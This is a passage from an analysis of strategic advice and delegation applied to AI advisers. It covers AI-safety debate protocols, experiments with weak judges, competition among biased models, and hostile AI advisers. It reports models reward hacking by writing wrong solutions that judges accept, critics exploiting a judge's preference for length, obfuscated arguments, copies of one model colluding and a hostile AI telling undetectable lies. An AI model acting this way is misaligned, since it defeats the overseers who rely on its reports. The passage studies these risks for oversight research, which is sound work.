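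The adviser must also be unable to find out the information withheld. Suppose b = 0.1 and head office believes the manager knows only which band of 20 million the right size falls in, but the manager has found out the exact size. The manager will claim the next band up whenever the right size is in the upper half of its band, except in the top band. If head office suspects nothing, its loss rises from 0.0033 to 0.0113, slightly more than under full delegation. If it knows that the manager is fully informed, the outcome is the same as with one-shot advice, a loss of 0.0308.

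Staged tests have the same weakness. Ivanov argues that they still work if the adviser already knows whether the state is above or below some level. This is true if the adviser knows that the state is below the level, but not always if he knows that it is above. In the example with seven tests, suppose the manager already knows that the right size is above 80 million. If the first test shows that it is below 90 million, the manager wants 95 million on average, and can get exactly that by reporting that it is above 90 million.

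A mistake about the bias can do even more damage. Suppose head office uses five bands because it believes b is 0.1, but the true bias is 0.11. The manager will then always report the next band up, unless the right size is already in the top band. If head office believes the reports, its loss rises to 0.0353, nearly three times the 0.0121 it would lose under full delegation and more than it would lose from one-shot advice.

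Head office can protect itself by using four bands instead of five. The manager will then report honestly with any bias up to 0.125. A manager with a bias of 0.1 will report honestly even with some extra information, as long as it does not raise their estimate more than 2.5 million above the middle of the band. The loss is 0.0052, still well below the 0.0087 under capped delegation.

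## AI systems as debaters and competing advisers

The models so far take the adviser's bias as given. But a developer can influence an AI adviser's bias by choosing what to reward in training. Debate, the best-known proposal that uses this influence, trains AI systems to win arguments against each other in front of a judge who knows less than they do. A more recent proposal doesn't try to change the systems' biases and instead relies on competition between systems whose biases differ.

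### Debate before a weaker judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). One AI system answers a question, another argues against the answer, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, decides who wins. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so their interests are opposed by design. The authors hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

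*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that has written a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system defends the function by going through it step by step. The dispute narrows to how a library function behaves, and then to which version of the library the program uses. The judge can check the version quickly without understanding the rest of the program.

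Irving and colleagues proved that debate can lead a judge with limited computing power to the right answers to questions far too complex for the judge to work through alone. Their proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

Debate differs from pure cheap talk because the judge can check any small piece of an argument, even if the whole is too long to check. Debaters also have simpler motives than biased advisers. A debater only wants to win, whereas the manager and the finance director in the earlier examples each want a plant of a particular size.

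### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, so they know that at least one of the ten claims is false. But they would have to factor the number to find out which, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. An opponent who has to challenge one of the ten claims will therefore probably choose a true one.

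Beth Barnes described this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, in 2020. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, it also arose without prompting in experiments. It gets worse as arguments get longer. If every claim splits into ten smaller ones and the argument is three levels deep, an opponent who guesses will find a single flaw in only one debate in a thousand. A 2024 protocol avoids the problem by requiring the first debater to write out the complete argument in a form the judge could check, but this gives up much of the efficiency that makes debate attractive.

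In the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One system, the prover, argues for an answer. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each claim is to be true. The debate proceeds as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the right answer is yes. A program draws "yes" or "no" at random with that probability, and the prover earns a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
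2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too low, about right or too high. It then divides the question into a few smaller claims that together settle it.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false among the smaller claims.
4. The program draws one combination using these probabilities and works out what it implies for the larger question. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, the prover gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses it.
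5. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and the process repeats from step 2 with higher stakes.
6. At the last level, a human judge decides whether the claim is true, and the judge's verdict replaces the random draw.

Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses.

Suppose the prover divides a false claim into ten parts, of which exactly one is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator can say that one part is false and that each is equally likely to be the one, which gives each part a 90 per cent probability of being true. This is consistent with giving the whole claim a probability of zero, so the prover has gained nothing so far. If the prover then picks a part at random and says that 90 per cent is too low, it will gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time. Its average gain is zero, so the estimator avoids a loss without knowing which part is false.

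Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that this protocol rewards honesty. An honest prover who can answer all the smaller claims receives an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to small errors. For any prover, the estimator has a strategy that limits the prover's average reward to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small margin.

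If a claim requires all ten of its parts to be true, and each part has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the claim can fail up to 50 per cent of the time. That is ten times as often as each part, so ρ is 10. For the claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do, ρ is 4, because a 5 per cent chance of a fatal flaw in each study can overturn the claim up to 20 per cent of the time.

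If the prover has only a very sensitive argument for a correct answer, the protocol rejects the argument because it cannot distinguish it from an obfuscated one. The protocol therefore suits conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence better than it suits mathematical proofs. The estimator's work also grows rapidly with the number of parts in each division. The bound on this work contains a factor of 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten.

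An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error, which a July 2026 revision corrects by changing the definition of sensitivity. The theorem assumes that the judge's verdicts at the last level are right, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human error as an open problem.

### Experiments with debate

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. The experimenters often assign the answer, so that the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time.

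*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate and consultancy on people who judged claims about COVID-19. It reports that debate made the judges more accurate, while consultancy made them slightly less so. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for a set of experiments on little-known developments in science and technology. The judges chose between two statements, read three short speeches from each side, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the speeches for both sides. Carro and colleagues also ran the experiment with weaker AI models as judges.

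The table gives the judges' accuracy before and after each arrangement.

| Study | Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | People | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 84.4% → 76.6% |

The evidence that debate helps people is encouraging but limited. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the debate group started 10 points below the consultancy group and so had more room to improve. Judging by the percentages, the groups had only about 90 and 80 people, so the 9-point difference in final accuracy could be due to chance. The COVID-19 study found a statistically significant difference of 10 points.

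Carro and colleagues got their best results by combining the votes of several human judges who had each read the debate. When they weighted the votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting the judges discuss the debate afterwards added nothing.

Among AI judges, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

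*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In its experiments, a stronger model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its own solution, not an assigned one. In the debates, another copy of that model, the critic, was free to agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The last column of the table shows how much adding the critic changed the judge's score, on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions.

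| Debater | Judge | Problems | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |

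The critic helped in the three pairings where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. For the critic to help, the judge also had to check its objections instead of just summarising them. In the other two pairings, judges checked the solution much less often when they had a critic. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

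Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions, and the critic's opening statement produced nearly all of it. Rebuttals made no measurable difference in these experiments, although in the theory of two opposed advisers a rebuttal can turn partial revelation into full revelation.

### Training the debaters

In all these experiments, the models argued as instructed, without any training to win debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In the single-adviser version, the model was rewarded for convincing the judge that its solution was right. It soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its true accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

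In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who earned whatever the solver failed to earn. The judge remained reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent in the single-adviser version and 77.3 per cent for a model rewarded using the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues attach less importance to this small improvement in peak accuracy than to accuracy staying near its peak, because a developer without the correct answers would not know when to stop training.

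The critic could also learn to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but also cut some useful explanation. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. They also cite an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which debate training made the solver more accurate but also taught the critic to win with spurious objections.

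### Competition among differently biased models

In debate, the developer makes the advisers' interests opposed. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, asked whether models' existing biases might oppose each other enough. In their model, each of several developers chooses a rule for how its AI system will respond to every possible conversation, then deploys the system. The user knows these rules, talks to the systems and then acts. Each developer cares which action the user takes, and all the systems have the same information.

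Collina and colleagues' main condition is that some weighted average of the developers' interests comes close to the user's own, even if no single developer's interests do. They give the example of a doctor who consults AI systems from rival drug companies. Every company wants patients to get better, but each also wants to sell its own drug. Because a sale for one company is a lost sale for another, these commercial interests cancel out in the average, leaving only the interest in patients' health.

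An example shows why competition helps. Suppose that 40 of 100 patients would do better on drug A and 60 on drug B. The doctor and both companies value each correct prescription at 1, and each prescription transfers 2 from the losing company to the winning one. If the maker of A had the only AI system, it would recommend A for the 40 patients who would do better on it and for almost 40 of the others. The doctor would have just enough reason to follow each recommendation, but would prescribe correctly for only about 60 patients, no better than by giving everyone B.

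With two systems, the companies' combined payoff is twice the number of correct prescriptions, because the transfers cancel. That total is 200 if the systems reveal everything and less if the doctor makes mistakes. So in any outcome with mistakes, at least one company gets less than it would if the doctor were told everything. That company can gain by deploying a system that tells the doctor everything, whatever the other company does, so no outcome with mistakes is an equilibrium.

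Collina and colleagues proved this in general. If the weighted average matches the user's interests to within ε, and a single perfectly aligned model could tell the user the best action, the user gets within 2ε of the best possible result in every equilibrium. This is a stronger guarantee than in the standard model, where an uninformative equilibrium always exists. If the user instead tests all the models and deals only with the best one, the user gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned model would provide, even if the perfectly aligned model could not convey everything.

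With squared losses and constant biases, the condition requires a weighted average of the biases to be zero. It holds exactly for a manager with a bias of 0.1 and a finance director with a bias of −0.1. It fails for the two advisers in the example with two budgets, whose biases were (3, 1) and (−1, 4), because both want to spend more on the laboratory. Adding a third adviser with a bias of (−2, −5) would satisfy it. If all the biases point in the same direction, the guarantee can become worthless. For biases of 0.1 and 0.2, ε is about 0.2, so the guarantee allows an extra loss of 0.4, while deciding without any information gives a loss of only 0.0833.

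The theorem relies heavily on developers being unable to change their systems' responses after deployment. In the uniform example, a single adviser who could make this commitment would choose to reveal the state exactly, so competition would be unnecessary. Collina and colleagues justify the assumption on the grounds that a deployed model has fixed weights. They add that cheap talk may become the better description as AI systems remember and adapt more between conversations.

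They also tested whether the condition is plausible. They wrote 100 variations of a prompt asking a language model to judge ethical scenarios, and another 100 asking it to rate films. The target was another prompt's output for the ethical judgements and real people's average ratings for the films. The best weighted average had a mean squared error about 52 per cent lower than the best single variation for the ethical judgements, and 71 per cent lower for the films. A simple average did badly, but the theorem requires only that suitable weights exist, not that the user knows them. In a third test, weighted averages of nine language models' opinions matched individual survey respondents better than any single model did.

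These tests measured average errors, while the theorem depends on the largest error among the outcomes that matter. They also show only that the models' opinions vary enough, not that the models would compete as the theory predicts. Collina and colleagues simulated the competition separately, with up to six advisers and a handful of states and actions. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and in most cases adding a second adviser significantly improved the user's result.

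### Whether models make independent mistakes

Collina and colleagues suggest that their condition could hold because training is imprecise. If each model's interests differ from the user's in random ways, these errors will tend to cancel out across many models, although errors that all the models share will not.

Recent measurements suggest that AI judges often share errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that in juries made up of the same model, errors had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for one model family and 0.66 to 0.71 for another. The standard formula for averaging correlated errors implies that even an unlimited number of judges with a correlation of 0.7 is worth no more than about 1.4 independent ones. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

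*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 83 cases in which a specialised judging model was confident but wrong according to the reference answer. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three large language models was the same wrong answer. Some of the reference answers may be wrong, but the agreement shows that a second opinion from another kind of model may add little.

The debate experiment by Carro and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Enlarging a panel of AI judges from three to seven did not make it significantly more accurate. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven different judges from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, but did not improve panels of seven copies of the same model. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than an incorrect one.

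These figures concern judges, and advisers may differ. If they also hold for advisers, the designs with two advisers would be exposed to shared mistakes and shared bias. When both advisers make the same mistake, their reports agree and the decision maker has no warning, but the outcome is no worse than relying on either one. A shared bias does more damage, because it makes a second adviser who speaks after the first useless and leaves the designs based on private reports vulnerable to collusion.

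Biases may also come from the companies that train the models. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, compared versions of an open model before and after the training that instils a vendor's values. After this training, the model was much less able to change its recommendations in business scenarios when circumstances gave it good reason to. The training also changed how the model prioritised different stakeholders. A decision maker who wants opposed advisers might therefore find them by using models from different vendors, but only if the vendors' priorities bias the models in opposite directions.

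### Whether copies collude

Advisers usually need to communicate to collude, and it is easy to run two software advisers with no intended link between them. The separation fails if they find another way to exchange messages.

Identical copies of a model may collude even when they are perfectly separated and cannot communicate. This is an inference from the theory, not an experimental finding. When head office acts on the lower of two private reports, honesty is an equilibrium because neither adviser gains by exaggerating alone. But two copies of one model that receive the same data will tend to give the same report. If training leads both copies to add 10 million, the plant grows by 10 million.

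Opposed rewards protect the judge better than separation does. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the solver and the critic were the same model, but their rewards always added up to 1, so they could not both gain by cooperating against the judge. But if both copies also had a goal outside the debate that training did not reward, such as getting the judge to adopt a particular policy, they could still gain by agreeing.

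### How judges and users respond to advice

The standard model of cheap talk predicts that advice never leaves a decision maker worse off on average than having none, because they can always ignore it. The experiments above bear on this basic prediction, but they do not test the model directly, because none of them gives an AI adviser a bias of known size and measures how precise its reports are.

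Consultancy sometimes made judges less accurate. In the COVID-19 study, the accuracy of judges with mainstream beliefs fell from 63.4 to 55.9 per cent after they heard a single adviser. Claude Sonnet 4 also became significantly less accurate as a judge after consultancy. Like the participants in the laboratory tests of mediated advice, these judges believed too much of what they heard. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

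A judge who accepts whatever the adviser recommends has in effect delegated the decision. In the uniform example, this can work better than discounting the advice. At b = 0.1, a head office that believed every report would lose about 0.0100, compared with 0.0308 if it discounted the reports correctly and the manager responded to the discounting. Believing every report leads to much larger losses when the adviser may be arguing for the opposite of the truth, as an assigned consultant does half the time.

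People distinguish between taking advice and handing over a decision. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, showed 121 participants three AI advisers' responses to everyday dilemmas, then asked which adviser, if any, they would use for new tasks. Participants rejected all three in 12 per cent of choices when the task was to give advice, and in 38 per cent when the adviser would act on their behalf.

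Participants choosing whom to ask about a dilemma most often picked an adviser who shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. This preference was weaker for the new tasks. The tasks were hypothetical and the dilemmas had no correct answers, so the study cannot show whether participants were right to be reluctant to delegate. It suggests that a better way of taking advice may be useful even where delegation has the lower loss in theory, because many people would refuse to delegate.

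### What software makes easier, and what it makes harder

No experiment has compared the designs in the earlier sections using AI advisers, so the following points are inferences from what each design requires.

Software makes it easier to maintain noise in an adviser's messages. A program can apply the exact error rate required, accept only one message and delete the original, so that the adviser cannot repeat the message and head office cannot check it. A program can also act as a neutral mediator that randomises in fixed proportions, without the temptation a human mediator would face to give better advice than the rule allows.

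Restricting what the adviser learns should also be simpler. Head office can give an AI adviser only the band of 20 million that contains the right size of the plant, or add a secret number to the figure before the adviser sees it. When tests are run in sequence, it can withhold each result until the adviser has reported the previous one. But the adviser may work out the missing detail from its training or other data, and preventing this becomes harder as advisers become more capable.

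A promise to stop asking, however, becomes harder to keep. In the two-round conversation with a bias of 0.1, a lottery ends the talk with probability 4/9, and this risk keeps the adviser honest. If head office can restart an AI adviser from the same point, it can rerun the lottery until the conversation continues. An adviser trained under those conditions would learn that the risk is not real and would exaggerate. The system that runs the conversation would have to prevent restarts, and head office would have to be unable to change that system.

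Most of the designs also require the decision maker to know the adviser's bias. Vendors seldom publish anything that corresponds to b, but an AI adviser's bias is easier to measure than a human's. Head office could give the AI thousands of past cases in which the right plant size is now known, and compare its recommendations with those sizes. This works only if the adviser behaves in the tests as it does in real use. The tests have to be repeated whenever the vendor updates the model, because even a small increase in bias can undo a design such as the five bands.

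## What happens to each design as the adviser comes to know more

The comparisons so far fix the range of possible states and vary the bias. The effect of an adviser coming to know more is easier to see if we fix the bias and let the range grow. Let B be the bias in ordinary units and L the width of the range over which the adviser knows the state and the decision maker does not. The bias as a share of that range is b = B/L. If a manager always wants to spend 10 million too much, b is 0.2 when L is 50 million, 0.1 when L is 100 million and 0.01 when L is 1 billion.

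L leaves out whatever neither party knows, because that uncertainty adds the same amount to the loss under every arrangement. L grows when the adviser learns something new about an old question or when the decision maker turns to questions that only the adviser understands.

### How the losses grow

Losses are squared distances, so multiplying the earlier losses by L² converts them to the new scale. Full delegation has a loss of B² for every L. Capped delegation has a loss of B² − 4B³/(3L), which approaches B² as L grows because the ceiling binds in a smaller share of states.

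The loss from consulting one fully informed adviser keeps growing with L. With the best mediator it is B(L − B)/3, and no noisy channel or conversation can do better. Full delegation beats one-shot advice once L exceeds about 3.46B, and it beats the best mediator once L exceeds 4B. For a manager with a bias of 10 million, the best mediator therefore raises the value of L above which head office should delegate only from about 35 million to 40 million.

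A mediator helps so little because it can remove only a third of the adviser's loss in the lowest state under one-shot advice. The lowest interval is never wider than 4B, so its midpoint is at most B away from what the adviser wants in that state. The adviser's loss there is therefore at most B², and the mediator reduces the loss by at most B²/3, however large L is. The best mediator's loss exceeds that of full delegation by B(L − 4B)/3, which grows without limit as L increases. When L is 1 billion, head office's typical error is about 57 million with or without a mediator, compared with 10 million under full delegation.

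Limiting what the adviser learns avoids this growth. The bands must be at least 2B wide to keep the adviser honest, whatever the range, so the loss stays close to (2B)²/12, or B²/3. It is somewhat higher when L is not a multiple of 2B, but never exceeds 0.75B² once L is above 4B. Adding a list of permitted actions lowers the loss to about B²/4, with bands 1.5B wide. With staged tests, the lower limit on the loss is 4B³/(3L), which shrinks as L grows.

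When two advisers with opposite biases speak in turn, the loss is 2B³/(3L), and a rebuttal reduces it to zero once L is at least 4B. The loss also falls as L grows in less favourable equilibria. In *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, Battaglini, Lai and colleagues give a loss equivalent to 16B³/(3L) for an older equilibrium with two opposed advisers, which is smaller than the loss from full delegation once L exceeds about 5.3B. If both advisers are biased in the same direction and speak in turn, the loss grows with L, as it does with one adviser.

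The table gives each loss as a multiple of B², so full delegation always scores 1.

| Design | L = 3.7B (b = 0.27) | L = 5B (b = 0.2) | L = 10B (b = 0.1) | L = 100B (b = 0.01) | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 1.14 | 2.08 | 8.33 | 833 | Nothing |
| One-shot advice | 1.14 | 1.52 | 3.08 | 33.0 | No further questions |
| Best mediator or noisy channel | 0.90 | 1.33 | 3.00 | 33.0 | A known bias, and randomisation that nobody checks or overrides |
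| Full delegation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | A promise not to overrule |
| Capped delegation | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.99 | The same promise, a known bias and an enforceable ceiling |
| Limited information, one report | 1.14 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Control over what the adviser learns, and an upper limit on the bias |
| Staged tests, lower limit | 1.14 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.013 | Test results that reach the adviser one at a time |
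| Two opposed advisers, no rebuttal | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.007 | Known, opposite biases, no mistakes and no collusion |

A two-round conversation matches the best mediator only when L is at least 8B.

Advice becomes more useful as L grows. The best mediator removes (1 − 2b)² of the loss from deciding alone, which is 64 per cent at L = 10B and 96 per cent at L = 100B. Full delegation removes 88 and 99.9 per cent in the same two cases. A firm that relies on advice will therefore make better decisions as its adviser learns more, but it will fall further behind a rival that delegates to an equally well-informed adviser with the same bias.

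### What a better-informed adviser demands of each design

A promise to let the adviser decide becomes easier to keep as L grows, because breaking it leads back to one-shot advice, whose loss rises with L. Alonso and Matouschek give a condition for when reputation alone can stop the decision maker from overruling the adviser. Under that condition, the lowest discount factor that sustains full delegation falls from 0.66 at L = 5B to 0.32 at L = 10B and 0.03 at L = 100B.

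Limiting the adviser's information becomes harder. A manager with a bias of 10 million can be allowed to know the right size of a plant only to within 20 million, whether the whole range is 100 million or 1 billion. If the manager learns the exact size and head office suspects nothing, the loss rises to at most 4B²/3. But if head office knows that the manager is fully informed, the two are back to one-shot advice, where the loss grows with the range and is 33B² at L = 100B.

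Designs with two advisers have a similar weakness, because a mistake can lead to an action anywhere in the range. Take the two-part code, in which each adviser supplies half of the answer, and suppose each of them sees an unrelated number with a small probability ε. A mistake by either one makes the action roughly random, which costs L²/6 on average. The code then loses about εL²/3, while full delegation to one of the advisers loses about B² + εL²/6. The code is better only if

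ε < 6B²/L².

This allows each adviser an error rate of 1.5 per cent at L = 20B but only 0.06 per cent at L = 100B. A pair of advisers keeps its advantage only if their reliability improves faster than their range grows.

### Bias that grows with knowledge, and better evidence

The scaling argument assumes that the bias stays the same as the adviser learns more. If the bias B instead grows in proportion to L, b doesn't change, every loss grows with L², and the designs keep the same ranking. At b = 0.1, for example, one-shot advice loses about three times as much as full delegation, whatever the value of L. If the bias grows faster than L, b eventually passes 1/4, where the best mediator overtakes full delegation, and then 1/2, where a single fully informed adviser is no longer any use.

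An adviser may also learn more by collecting better evidence about a question whose range of possible answers stays the same. Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani (2011) study this case in *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission*, using the model of repeated trials described earlier. After n trials, honest advice leaves an average loss of 1/[6(n + 2)], and full delegation adds b². The adviser will report the exact number of successes only if b(n + 2) is at most 1/2.

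For b = 0.1, their equilibrium conditions give the following losses.

| Trials | Advice | Full delegation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0833 | 0.0933 |
| 1 | 0.0556 | 0.0656 |
| 3 | 0.0333 | 0.0433 |
| 4 | 0.0417 | 0.0378 |
| 5 | 0.0323 | 0.0338 |
| 6 | 0.0443 | 0.0308 |
| 8 | 0.0300 | 0.0267 |
| No limit | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |

With three trials, the possible estimates of the state are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which are 2b apart, just far enough that the adviser gains nothing by exaggerating. A fourth trial brings the estimates closer together, and the adviser will say only whether there were fewer than two successes, so the advice gets worse even though the evidence is better. A fifth trial makes up the loss, because the adviser can now credibly distinguish three groups: no successes, one or two, and three or more.

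Argenziano and colleagues found the same irregular pattern around a rising trend at every bias they calculated. Advice does best here while the adviser is uncertain enough to report honestly. At b = 0.1, full delegation has a lower loss than advice from the sixth trial onwards.

### Advisers who choose what to learn

Advice can also beat delegation when the adviser decides how much to find out and bears the cost. Suppose b = 0.1 and each trial costs the adviser 0.01, in the same units as the losses. An adviser with full authority runs two trials, because a third would reduce the loss from uncertainty by only 0.0083. The decision maker then loses 0.0417 from the remaining uncertainty and 0.0100 from the bias, or 0.0517 in all. An adviser who only gives advice also runs two trials and reports the result honestly, so the decision maker loses only 0.0417.

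The decision maker can get still more information by refusing to listen unless the adviser has run three trials. Three trials cost the adviser 0.03 and leave an uncertainty of 0.0333. The adviser prefers this to running none and having the decision maker choose 0.5, at a loss of 0.0833. The threat therefore reduces the decision maker's loss to 0.0333. If she ran the trials herself at the same cost per trial, she would stop after two and lose 0.0617, including the cost of the trials.

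The threat is possible because the uninformative equilibrium always exists. The threat has the same weakness as a promise not to ask again, since after two trials both parties would gain from an honest report. Argenziano and colleagues show that, without the threat, advice can still do well under stricter conditions on the bias and the cost.

If the decision maker cannot see how many trials the adviser has run, she will interpret every message as if the adviser had run the expected number, which makes running fewer less attractive. According to Argenziano and colleagues, decisions are still more precise when the number is visible. Their numerical results, from a preliminary paper, suggest that advice is best when the bias is low, that the decision maker should do her own research when the bias is high, and that delegation is best only in a fairly small range in between.

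An adviser may also choose which facts to learn. In the model of *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (Deimen and Szalay, 2018), both parties agree on what to do without news, but news can move their ideal actions by different amounts. The two ideal actions have the same variance σ² and a correlation ρ between 0 and 1. The adviser chooses how precisely to learn each one. The decision maker sees this choice but not the findings.

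An adviser with full authority learns their own ideal action exactly and takes it, so the decision maker's loss is 2σ²(1 − ρ). If the adviser could only give advice based on this knowledge, the decision maker would discount it, and the adviser would exaggerate in both directions. The adviser may do better to learn the decision maker's ideal action exactly, and their own only with noise, so that the decision maker believes the advice.

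The adviser still needs some knowledge of their own ideal. An adviser who knew nothing about it would expect it to be less extreme than the decision maker's, and would tone down the report. With the right amount of noise, the adviser's best estimate of their own ideal is also the action the decision maker would choose after hearing that estimate. The adviser then has no reason to distort the report, and the decision maker's loss is σ²(1 − ρ), half the loss under delegation. If σ is 10 million and ρ is 0.8, her typical error is 4.5 million with advice and 6.3 million under delegation.

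Both losses grow in proportion to σ², so in this model advice remains better than delegation however much there is to learn. The result requires extreme disagreements to be fairly likely, because only then is biased advice so ineffective that the adviser prefers to avoid the bias. Deimen and Szalay add that the decision maker must be able to observe what the adviser chooses to learn, as when a firm can see which files an in-house consultant requests. Otherwise the adviser has no reason to avoid the bias, and communication works badly. The result also doesn't apply to an adviser with a constant bias, such as the manager who always wants to spend 10 million more.

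### When the decision maker does not know the bias

The earlier designs mostly assume that the decision maker knows the bias. Uncertainty about the bias makes full delegation worse, because the expected loss is the variance of the bias plus the square of its average. If a manager's bias averages 10 million with a standard deviation of 10 million, the loss is twice what it would be with a bias of exactly 10 million. But this loss doesn't depend on L, so delegation is still better than deciding alone when the range is wide enough.

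Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, study delegation to an AI system whose beliefs and values are both uncertain. They find that a person should be willing to delegate every possible decision only if learning what the AI believes and wants would lead that person to agree with its preferences. This requires nearly perfect alignment, far more than delegating a limited class of decisions does.

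Herrmann and colleagues illustrate the difference with bets on rain. Suppose a system puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent when rain is certain and at 40 per cent when rain is impossible. A person who would otherwise guess 50 per cent does at least as well by letting the system decide whether to accept any simple bet on rain. The system will still make some obvious mistakes, such as refusing to pay 90 cents for a ticket that is certain to win a dollar. The example concerns a difference in beliefs, but they argue that greater accuracy can also compensate for a difference in values.

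They treat an AI's reach, the range of actions open to it, separately from its accuracy. A system with more options may face different and riskier decisions than the person would have. The comparison in terms of L leaves this out because it assumes that both parties choose from the same range of actions.

The comparison also assumes that the adviser wants something close to what the decision maker wants. Suppose instead that an adviser is either perfectly aligned or hostile, and that a hostile adviser with full authority chooses whichever end of the range is further from the state. The average loss from a hostile adviser is 7L²/12, compared with L²/12 from deciding alone. Full delegation is worthwhile only if the chance of hostility is below one in seven, however large L is. Greater knowledge strengthens the case for delegation only if the potential harm from a misaligned adviser does not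 grow as well.

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider an AI of this kind that advises on a medical treatment. The decision maker already knows what share of patients need the treatment and chooses which other facts about them to show the AI. The AI then reports how those facts relate to the need for treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating a patient is worth 0.

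Suppose 40 per cent of patients need the treatment, and the AI sees a feature that 60 per cent have. In the best case, the patients without the feature are exactly the ones who need the treatment. An aligned AI reports this, and the decision maker gains 0.4 per patient. A hostile AI could claim that the treatment would help two-thirds of the patients with the feature and none of the others. This matches the known total of 40 per cent, so she can't detect the lie. She treats the 60 per cent with the feature, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient.

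The decision maker can limit the damage by showing the AI only a feature that few patients have. If 25 per cent of patients need the treatment and 1 per cent have the feature, a hostile AI can mislead her about at most that 1 per cent. It can't persuade her to treat the other 99 per cent, because she would treat them only if she believed at least half needed it, and she knows the overall share is too low. Showing the AI so little also limits how much an aligned AI can help. When about half of patients need the treatment, a rare feature protects her less, because the AI could credibly recommend treating either group.

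Fudenberg and Liang find that as the decision maker gives more weight to the worst case, she should first stop relying on the AI for groups in which nearly everyone or hardly anyone needs treatment. She already knows roughly what to do there, so the AI has less to offer. She should stop last for groups that are close to evenly divided. Fudenberg and Liang also consider a decision maker who can limit how much the features reveal. If at most a third of patients need treatment, she should let the features reveal as much as they can when she gives the worst case little enough weight, and give the AI no information when she gives the worst case enough weight. In between, she should choose features that identify some patients who certainly need treatment, without distinguishing among the rest.

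A decision maker may also be wrong about the adviser's bias. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked people to make economic choices and then predict what GPT-4o would choose for a human user. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to the model's. People also tended to expect the model to choose as they had, and those with more experience of AI did not predict its choices more accurately. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may be closer to what people expect on average. He, Shorrer and Xia think people's tendency to project their own preferences onto the model is more likely to persist, because people with different preferences can't all be right that the same model would choose as they do.

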